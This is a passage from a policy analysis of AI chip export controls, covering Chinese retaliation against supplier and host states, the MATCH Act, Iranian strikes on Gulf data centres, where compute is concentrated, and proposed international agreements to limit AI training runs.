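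A Malaysian data-centre operator that evicts a Chinese customer to comply with BIS rules could face such a claim. The threat is weak if the operator has nothing in China to seize, but serious if it has Chinese shareholders, subsidiaries or suppliers. Operators with Chinese customers are more likely to have these ties.

### What the supplier states enforce

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could all expect retaliation if they enforced the chip controls, and none has adopted everything Washington wants.

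| | Its own controls | Where they stop short |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No exports to China of the most advanced (extreme-ultraviolet) lithography machines since 2019; licences for the better deep-ultraviolet machines since 2023, extended in 2024 | Older deep-ultraviolet machines and most servicing of machines already in China |
| Japan | Licences since July 2023 for 23 types of chip-making equipment, unless they go to one of 42 friendly countries | Less advanced equipment; servicing; the rules do not single out China |
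| South Korea | General controls on strategic goods and on national core technologies | No ban of its own to match the American ones on advanced memory and equipment |
| Taiwan | Licences for strategic goods; since June 2025 exporters need permission to supply Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC | Leaves much of the control over advanced chips to American law |

American law fills some of the gaps. In December 2024 BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to chip-making equipment for certain Chinese factories, but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan got no exemption. BIS also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

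Exposure to Chinese trade does not predict these choices well. Taiwan sends almost a third of its exports to China and Hong Kong, yet it blacklisted Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Its government needs American weapons and might need American forces, and its main chipmaker, TSMC, earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from customers in North America. China also threatens Taiwan militarily whether or not Taiwan restricts chip exports, so enforcement adds less danger than it would for a country on good terms with Beijing.

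South Korea's position is more awkward because Samsung and SK Hynix have billions of dollars invested in memory factories in China. The factories need a steady supply of new equipment, and Chinese officials can inspect, tax or delay them. Until the end of 2025, the companies had open-ended American permission to send equipment there. BIS replaced it with one-year approvals, so the factories now depend on both the American and Chinese governments. Seoul has been cautious about writing its own rules, probably in part because of the THAAD dispute.

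The Netherlands has the smallest share of exports at stake but is the most vocal in resisting American demands. Its objection has more to do with the business it would give up, because most of that business belongs to one company, ASML. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, ASML got 29.1 per cent of its net sales from China in 2025 and expects about 20 per cent in 2026.

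### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), a bill before the US Congress, would give allies a deadline to copy American restrictions on chip-making equipment and require the Commerce Department to impose them if the allies refused. Its sponsors, from both parties, want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress will probably pass before the end of 2026.

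The Senate version gives the government 150 days, with one extension of up to 90. Commerce would then have to act against an ally that had not aligned, if diplomatic options had run out and delay would harm national security. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill, the House version allows 240 days and does not let officials waive the requirement for an ally whose rules fall short in practice. Both versions cover immersion lithography, the more capable kind of deep-ultraviolet machine. The Senate version would also require licences for repairs and software updates at listed Chinese factories, and officials would normally refuse those licences.

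The case for the bill is that China has been stocking up on machines that the current rules allow. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors, although the method is slow and only about 40 per cent of the chips are usable, compared with a normal 80 per cent.

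Opponents reply that the same machines make most of the ordinary chips in cars and household goods, and that a ban would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. Chinese suppliers' share of China's equipment purchases grew from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese competitor could hire ASML's local engineers and take the machines apart. These are good reasons to expect the controls to become less effective over time, but weaker reasons to oppose controls that only need to hold for a few years.

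IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is about 0.7 per cent of Dutch GDP, but the loss to the economy would be smaller because ASML buys many of its parts abroad, such as optics from Zeiss in Germany.

Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government wants to stop the MATCH Act, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" a week later. Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December and, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026), to appeal directly to Congress. When European officials complained to the White House, they were told that the bill was Congress's idea, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, has ruled out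 softening it to protect European companies.

The Dutch have yielded to American pressure on export controls before. During Trump's first term, American officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence for an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine bound for China lapse. In 2024 the Netherlands took over export licensing for two older lithography machine models from the United States.

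A small supplier state might in one respect prefer being forced to accept export limits to agreeing to them. China can blame the Dutch government for limits it adopts itself. If the US imposes them on ASML over Dutch protests, ASML still loses the sales, but the government can say it had no choice. Berendsen's visit to Beijing produced a joint declaration in favour of further talks on export controls, which would make that claim easier to defend. The claim would not protect ASML from Chinese lawsuits for complying with the limits.

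### The strikes on Gulf data centres

The UAE took a clearer side than the Netherlands, and its data centres faced physical attack, a danger that trade figures do not capture. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region stopped working. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its damaged UAE zones, EnterpriseAM reports.

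Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities" (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). That is hard to reconcile with the account of debris, and Iran gave no separate reason for the two sites in the UAE. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, but nobody has shown that it was using those buildings. RUSI's analysts think Iran probably did not know whether it was, and that Iran also wanted to frighten off investors and disrupt daily life.

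In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain in response to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). The Guard also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi. In July it said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain, but nobody has confirmed this (Thubron, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*).

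The strikes matter to host states because the American ownership that reassures BIS also made the data centres targets. They had nothing to do with export controls, and the chip rules are not mainly aimed at Iran. The UAE's close ties to Washington helped it win easier access to chips four months after the strikes, but also drew it into the war. Security consultants say that strong protection can add up to 5 per cent to a data centre's construction cost, but most of that money goes on fences and gates, which do not stop drones.

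No South-East Asian host faces a comparable threat from China today. But a government planning for a data centre's whole life might wonder which side's military will use it in ten years.

### China's response to the November 2026 rule

China directed its criticism of BIS's remote-access rule at the United States. On 17 November its commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and said China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of interfering in China's normal cooperation with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

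By early December China had announced no specific countermeasure to the US chip curbs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Xi could have retaliated by cutting off minerals, but that would have ended the truce days before he hosted Trump. China's suspensions of its mineral export restrictions now run out in January, so he can decline to renew them.

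China had a lot to lose from the rule. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

Beijing's public tone towards South-East Asia was friendly. A commentary in the state-run Global Times, *US chip curbs cloud Southeast Asia's AI ambitions as China-ASEAN ties deepen*, blamed Washington for the region's difficulties and listed what China offered, including an upgraded free-trade agreement from 1 December and 100 scholarships at a digital academy. It made no threats. That fits China's interests, since the region's governments had not written the rule and might still enforce it leniently.

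Beijing has been sterner in the past. In April 2025 its commerce ministry warned countries not to make trade deals with the United States at China's expense, and promised countermeasures against those that did. That November it told Malaysia that it had "grave concerns" about the trade agreement in which Malaysia promised to align with American export controls. No known Chinese sanctions followed. But Malaysia had done little beyond signing the agreement, and China might react differently if officials in Johor began removing Chinese companies from data centres. Fulcrum warns that governments in the region could lose access to American technology if they lean too far towards China, but that complying too eagerly with Washington could alienate Beijing and lose them a major source of funding for digital infrastructure. Beijing could reduce that funding without announcing it.

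### Remedies

Lithuania's treatment helped persuade the EU to adopt its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which has been in force since December 2023 and lets the EU retaliate when another country uses trade or investment to force a member state to change its policy. The Commission investigates, and a qualified majority of governments (at least 55 per cent, representing 65 per cent of the population) has to agree that coercion took place. The EU then tries to negotiate. If that fails, it can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, or exclude companies from public contracts.

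The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *China's sanctions regime and Lithuania* (2022) suggested that Lithuania might be the first case for the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. The EU did not use the instrument over Lithuania or Nexperia, and has apparently never used it against anyone. The procedure can take most of a year, while the shortage of Nexperia chips hit carmakers within weeks. Member states with large exports to China also have reason to hesitate. The instrument could deter China without being used, but only if Beijing believes those governments would vote to use it.

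The instrument has recently come up in relation to the United States. France's trade minister said of the MATCH Act that "all European Union instruments remain available", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, and added that Paris would not react impulsively. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that EU trade ministers discussed a joint response on 30 November and agreed that one would matter if the bill passed, but did not decide what it would be. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly asked them to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington.

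Countries in South-East Asia have less protection against retaliation. Their regional association, ASEAN, has no common trade policy and no equivalent of the EU's instrument, and its members compete for the same data centres. If China punished Malaysia by moving its business to Indonesia, the Indonesian government would have little reason to object.

Compensation has a better record, though a short one. In 2022 the Commission approved a €130 million Lithuanian programme of support for companies that China had shut out. Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit for projects with Lithuania and its neighbours. The worst case for 2022 was a loss of half a per cent of Lithuania's GDP, about €280 million, which the EU could have covered with 0.002 per cent of its own GDP. Small countries are easy to hurt, but their losses are also cheap to cover. South Korea's estimated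 loss was much larger, at $7.5 billion, and Washington did not offer to cover it, although the missile system was American.

Money helps an exporter who has lost customers, but it does little for a factory that can't get dysprosium or a ten-cent chip. The factory needs stockpiles or a second supplier, which take years to build. Washington has so far mainly offered chips and lower tariffs to states that enforce. Malaysia's exports to China equal a tenth of its GDP, and no one has promised to make up the loss if China stops buying.

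## How the concentration of chips and data centres changes who must enforce

Washington could afford to compensate small states for Chinese retaliation if only a few of them had to enforce, but probably not if thirty did. The number depends on how concentrated the chips are, which can be measured in several ways. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), separately examine how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies supplied the chips. These measures can point to different countries even for one building, since a data hall in Johor, Malaysia, can belong to a Singapore landlord, house an American cloud company's servers and run on chips designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan.

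### Who makes the chips

American chipmakers supply more than 95 per cent of the world's specialised AI chips, or accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which uses the Oxford data of Hawkins and colleagues. Only the United States and China have accelerators from domestic suppliers. Factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of the world's accelerators.

Google may be Nvidia's fastest-growing rival. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The whole world's capacity in January was just over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power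 as Nvidia this year, according to an Epoch AI estimate in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. These totals are approximate because they rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates.

### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

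OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts it under the cloud companies they rent from. This is sensible for enforcement, since the owner can cut off a customer. The data leave out smuggled chips, group a significant minority of buyers as "Other", and do not include where a company's chips are.

### Where they stand

Location is the hardest of these to measure. The Oxford team counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, run by nine big providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, in 33 countries. The United States had 26, China 22 and the EU 27. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives the method's main limitation as counting a region with a thousand chips the same as one with a hundred thousand.

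Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates the size of individual sites from satellite images and permits. By late 2026 it covered 99 sites, and the five largest, all in the United States, together held about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. The 86 sites it listed in September accounted for about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

The best estimates of each country's share of computing power come from an older Epoch AI dataset of chip clusters. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* took the 482 clusters with a known location and speed, and found that the United States had 77.6 per cent of their computing power and China 10.8 per cent. The dataset, introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), relies on public information, so it omits clusters that their owners keep secret. Other commonly quoted figures are similar. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the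 United States 75 per cent and China 15, and Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives 70 and 15, citing Epoch AI.

China's share is especially uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates it at about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent in electrical power, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. The official Chinese total for June 2025, which Tao reports, was 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or about 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the Institute for Progress estimates 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. Both estimates are more recent than the official one, and the Institute for Progress also counts smuggled chips and about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad.

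### How much compute a few states would cover

Based on the cluster figures, enforcement by the United States alone would cover about 78 per cent of the world's compute, and adding China would raise this to 88 per cent. None of these sources ranks the other countries by compute, so the shares for the top five and top ten can only be estimated, using the Oxford regions.

- Half of the regions are in just five countries, according to Keegan (2025), in *Just 32 countries have an AI data center*. That is 66 regions. The United States and China have 48, so the other three countries have about 18.
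- The fifth country therefore has at most six regions, and so does each country below it. The sixth to tenth countries together have at most 30. They have at least 12, since the remaining 66 regions are spread over 28 countries.
- Suppose compute outside the United States and China is spread in the same way as regions. The third to fifth countries would then have 18 of every 84 units of it, and the third to tenth would have between 30 and 48.

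| Jurisdictions that enforce | Share of cloud regions with AI chips | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 78% |
| United States and China | 36% | 88% |
| Top five | about 50% | about 91% |
| Top ten | 59–73% | about 93–95% |

Countries with more regions probably have bigger ones too, so the top ten may cover somewhat more than this. Undisclosed clusters could make the real figure lower.

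The 5 to 7 per cent outside the top ten would still be at least 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a forbidden training run. Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 Europe will hold about 5 per cent of world compute, and other countries outside the United States and China another 11 per cent. A training limit that ignored all these countries would exempt about 60 gigawatts, twice the capacity of the whole world at the start of 2026.

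China will not enforce American export rules against itself, so the figure that matters for those rules is the 11.6 per cent of compute in third countries, where Chinese customers can rent it. Most of the chips are in the United States, so a training limit depends on US enforcement more than on any other state's, and no other government can compel it.

### The argument that a small group is enough

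Chipmaking is concentrated, so a chip agreement would probably need few members. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set and monitor safety rules for AI, and members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to states the agency had not found compliant. A state could get chips later by complying.

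Belfield argues that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part in enforcement, because their companies control the steps in chipmaking that others cannot easily copy. Many of those steps have only one supplier, whereas each sensitive good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Buyers also cannot rely on stockpiles for long, because each new generation of chips soon outperforms the last. The five would have their own reasons not to supply a compute haven, because it would undercut their safety rules and their companies.

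The group could probably survive one member's defection, since the others could still withhold essential chip inputs. China has bought hundreds of Dutch lithography machines, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, still limits Huawei's chip production.

Belfield acknowledges that controls encourage smuggling but wrote in 2024 that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant". It looks larger now. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 is about 4 per cent of the world's compute and a third of China's. The global share might be tolerable for a limit on the largest training runs anywhere, but the Chinese share is a serious failure for a rule meant to keep chips out of China.

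Policing first sales would not have caught most of the known cases. The servers in Singapore's fraud cases came from Dell and Supermicro, which can report a server's destination only as reliably as their customer does. Belfield suggests starting with a chip registry based on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Such a registry would have recorded Nvidia's sale to Dell but not where the chips went next. Belfield's later stages add random audits and a record of every change of owner. The small group can write the rules and run the registry, but it would need other governments, such as those of Singapore and Malaysia, to let auditors into warehouses and data centres.

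Belfield's list of six companies already looks out of date. It does not include AMD, which makes AI chips, or Oracle and SpaceX, which own two of the largest data centres. Adding them would be easy, as the list would still be short.

The diversion record favours Belfield in one respect. Two cases make up most of the publicly alleged smuggling, so close checks on a few dozen of the largest buyers might have stopped much of it. But investigators may find large schemes more easily than small ones, and the Supermicro scheme, if the charges are true, began inside that small group.

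The United States approved chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia in return for investment and alignment with it, without any agency checking how they regulate AI. Belfield had expected importers like these to resent losing access to chips because they lacked a proper AI regime. Five states may be able to withhold chips from everyone else, but each will sometimes prefer to sell them.

### Bargaining power for states that hold something scarce

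South Korea has leverage because it controls exports of a scarce input, high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia will also get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte in 2028, which implies about 100 times Huawei's total output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A Korean customs office that stops memory shipments therefore does more to limit Chinese compute than almost any host could by inspecting data centres. Seoul can ask Washington for a lot in return, such as longer approvals for Korean factories in China.

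Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls this kind of leverage a possible "depreciating asset", because buyers may look for other suppliers after a country has used it once. If a supplier state withholds an input from China to please Washington, China's chipmakers start to replace that input and the state loses leverage, so it should want Washington to compensate it in advance.

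Hosts also have leverage. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford team compared countries with compute to oil producers in a New York Times interview quoted by ITPro. The comparison works better for the Netherlands or Taiwan than for Malaysia. An oil producer can keep pumping after a dispute with its customers, but a host in a dispute with Washington cannot replace its chips, which soon go out of date.

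Being one of the few states that supply chips or host large data centres also attracts threats, from Chinese retaliation against suppliers to Iranian drones over Gulf data centres. A government that owns its compute may be more exposed to attack than one that hosts Amazon's, because if it runs public services from its own data centre, it may have nowhere to move them when the site is hit. A large American cloud company can move its work to another country, as Jesse Marks, an adviser quoted by EnterpriseAM, points out.

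### Enforcement through American companies

The United States can regulate many data centres abroad without the host country's consent, because international law lets a state regulate its own companies overseas. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American-operated share was 56 per cent of the value. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 per cent of the total value. American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in 8, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal.

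Richardson and colleagues combine this with an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The US government may have a legal claim over about 76 per cent of global capacity, or 80 per cent of AI capacity. The estimate is rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the construction in the Gulf and Malaysia, and because the operator is unknown for more than a third of the value. If the unknown operators were American as often as the known ones, the share would be about 88 per cent.

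The same method applies to the cluster figures. If American companies operate 56 per cent of the compute outside the United States and China, their share is about 6.5 per cent of the world total, which leaves about 5 per cent in third countries with other operators. If world compute has doubled since January, roughly in line with Europe 2031's growth rate of 2.2 times a year, that 5 per cent is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The host government's own enforcement matters most for this compute. Chinese customers who want to avoid American operators would also go there, and the 1 million H100-equivalents they already rent abroad would fill a large part of it.

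Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim over a company does not guarantee control. Control depends on whether the company cooperates and what the host country's law allows. A court there might, for example, order an American cloud company to keep serving a customer that Washington wants removed. American operators would probably side with Washington, since they need its chips, but the host could penalise them for it.

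#### Two classes of operator

The November 2026 rule uses this reach by exempting American-headquartered companies from the licences that local companies in the five newly listed countries must wait for. Operators with large Chinese customers also face uncertainty because, as Legal 500 notes, BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that has applied for a licence but not received one by the February deadline.

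The rule also makes suppliers check the customers of the operators they sell to. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows a licence is required. A Malaysian operator that has promised its tenants confidentiality therefore has to break the promise or risk losing its supply. Nvidia or Dell would refuse the sale, and the Malaysian trade ministry would not have to do anything.

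Host governments need to do little to monitor the American operators. The other data halls belong largely to local companies, some with political connections, and are the hardest for a minister to inspect. A government could have only a few sites to police and still find enforcement as unpopular as before.

The division in the UAE is different because G42 and Core42 are, for now, in the favoured class with the American firms. BIS has also said it intends to "favorably review" applications from MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. A government has more reason to help run the system when its national champion benefits from it. Malaysia might therefore enforce more willingly if, say, YTL could earn the same treatment by submitting to inspections.

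### States with few or no chips

More than 150 countries have almost no access to the compute needed to train advanced models, according to The Decoder. Their enforcement matters little for a limit on training, because nobody can train a large model there. It matters more for export rules, because a country with no AI chips can still register a shell company that buys them. Such a state can help by making companies declare their real owners and sharing that information. This takes no engineers, but a small territory that depends on registration fees has a lot to lose by doing it.

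*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that some countries of the global south could matter more directly, because developers could train highly capable AI in colocation data centres there. The Oxford census found public cloud AI chips in only one South American country, Brazil, and one African country, South Africa, so for most of the global south this is still only a possibility. It could happen quickly, since Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for inspections, as Belfield notes.

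### Chinese chips as an alternative supply

If Huawei sold large numbers of AI chips abroad, a host could ignore Washington and still fill its data centres, but Huawei is struggling to supply China. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei does not publish the number of chips in Horinger, so Epoch AI estimated it from satellite images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the site's electricity use. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, arriving at about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. It checked the power estimate against the site's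 substation and backup generators.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 1,246 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 |

Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Horinger data centre has 5.5 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI's database now lists for Colossus 2. It has 14 per cent of Colossus 2's power, and its chips do about 40 per cent as much work per megawatt. Even after an expansion planned for early 2028, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity. This is one site, and Huawei is building a slightly larger campus at Wuhu, but the comparison supports the view that China is short of chips rather than electricity.

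Huawei will also find it hard to increase production. ChinaTalk reports that much of Huawei's current output uses a stockpile of silicon that TSMC made before the controls tightened. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make from a blank wafer at SMIC, while similar chips take about three months at TSMC. Chinese demand has pushed up the price of Huawei's newest chip, the 950PR, by about 20 per cent, so Huawei has little reason to sell to Malaysia unless Beijing tells it to for political reasons.

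American sales to China could change this. The CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in a year would give it more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, and would help it build data centres around the world. Huawei would then have chips to spare. So far, conflicting American and Chinese rules have prevented this by accident. As of May, Washington required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, so no H200s could be shipped. Beijing's instruction also sends Chinese companies that want Nvidia chips to data centres in places like Johor, which makes enforcement by the host jurisdictions more important.

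#### DeepSeek and the use of Huawei chips

DeepSeek runs its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to optimise for it. V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. A government that wants AI for its hospitals or tax office could therefore run a good model on Chinese chips without needing anything from the United States.

Training models on Chinese hardware is harder than running finished ones on it. ChinaTalk rates the Ascend 910C as slightly worse for training than Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with the export rules. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips have begun to be used for training as well as for running finished models. Meituan reports training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak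 and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

The US threat to withhold chips is therefore likely to weaken first in countries that want to use AI and later in those that want to train it. Countries where Chinese companies already operate data centres, mostly in Africa and South Asia, are the most likely early customers for Chinese chips. A training limit would then need China to join Belfield's small group as a sixth producer, which would be a bigger change than adding any number of host countries.

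### Cheaper training and training across many sites

Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute. If so, a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, which only the largest companies could provide. Belfield says the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training changed this.

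The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, yet China's best models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this small gap partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Inspecting data centres cannot prevent distillation, because it requires access to the larger model but comparatively few chips. As training takes less compute, the 5 to 7 per cent of compute outside the top ten countries can produce better models, and enforcement by the states that host it matters more.

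Spreading training across many sites would make the chips harder to find. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that in December 2025 China switched on a research network that links computing centres in 40 cities and reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure may not apply to the largest training runs, which exchange far more data between chips than most other work. Linking sites also adds no chips, so it does not solve China's shortage.

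Splitting a training run across sites weakens the idea that a large run needs a large building that outsiders can see. If a developer could divide a run between rented halls in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, an inspector in each country might find only a few thousand chips and valid paperwork. BIS counts linked data centres as one, but its rule works only if somebody knows they are linked. To find out, the four governments would have to compare their customer records, and Malaysia does not yet have a full list of its own.

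## Limits on training and the problem of compute havens

No international agreement yet limits how much compute a developer may use to train an AI model. The closest proposal governments are discussing is a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign while Britain chairs the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should report risks and incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

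None of the four aims would limit compute. They would mostly bind companies that develop advanced models, and few small jurisdictions have such companies. Malaysia could probably accept all four without inspecting a data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and these may require more.

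Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, which give a better idea of what a real training limit would require of a small state.

### What the proposed agreements ask

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor runs above 10²². Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10²³, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them.

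A host that joined would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count as such a cluster. The host would then update its register every 90 days, accept continuous on-site monitoring, and admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand. The 120-day deadline would be very tight for Malaysia, which does not yet know who imports its AI chips. The American and Chinese governments would fund the coalition's regular budget, but each host would still need its own staff to find the chips.

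Supplier states would let monitors into chip and memory factories. They could sell AI chips to other members fairly freely, but they would need both American and Chinese consent to sell chip-making machines, even to a member. For example, ASML would need China's approval to ship a machine to Japan.

Countries that stayed out would normally get no AI chips and would need authorisation to buy many ordinary ones, since the draft also covers every chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access too. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to treat this as aggression.

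Belfield's proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, is milder. It builds on national rules that require extra scrutiny for training above 10²⁶ FLOP but do not ban it. A host country would check the risks of large runs in advance, collect usage reports from data centres and eventually admit auditors. A country that fell short would lose access only to the newest AI chips, which are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so its car and phone makers would not be affected.

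A third design would restrict trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify states, much as existing bodies check countries' aviation safety. To stay certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Developers would also need a licence for large training runs, and cloud companies would refuse service to unlicensed developers.

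| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²² | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ | Regulation above 10²⁴ |
| Main task for a host | Declare and open every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Regulate large runs and report on data centres | License developers and enforce the trade bar |
| What a non-member loses | Chips and chip-making machines, with sanctions or force if it develops dangerous AI | Large quantities of the newest chips | Trade in AI products with certified states |

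### How few chips a haven needs

A simple calculation shows how large a data centre would have to be to break each limit:

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

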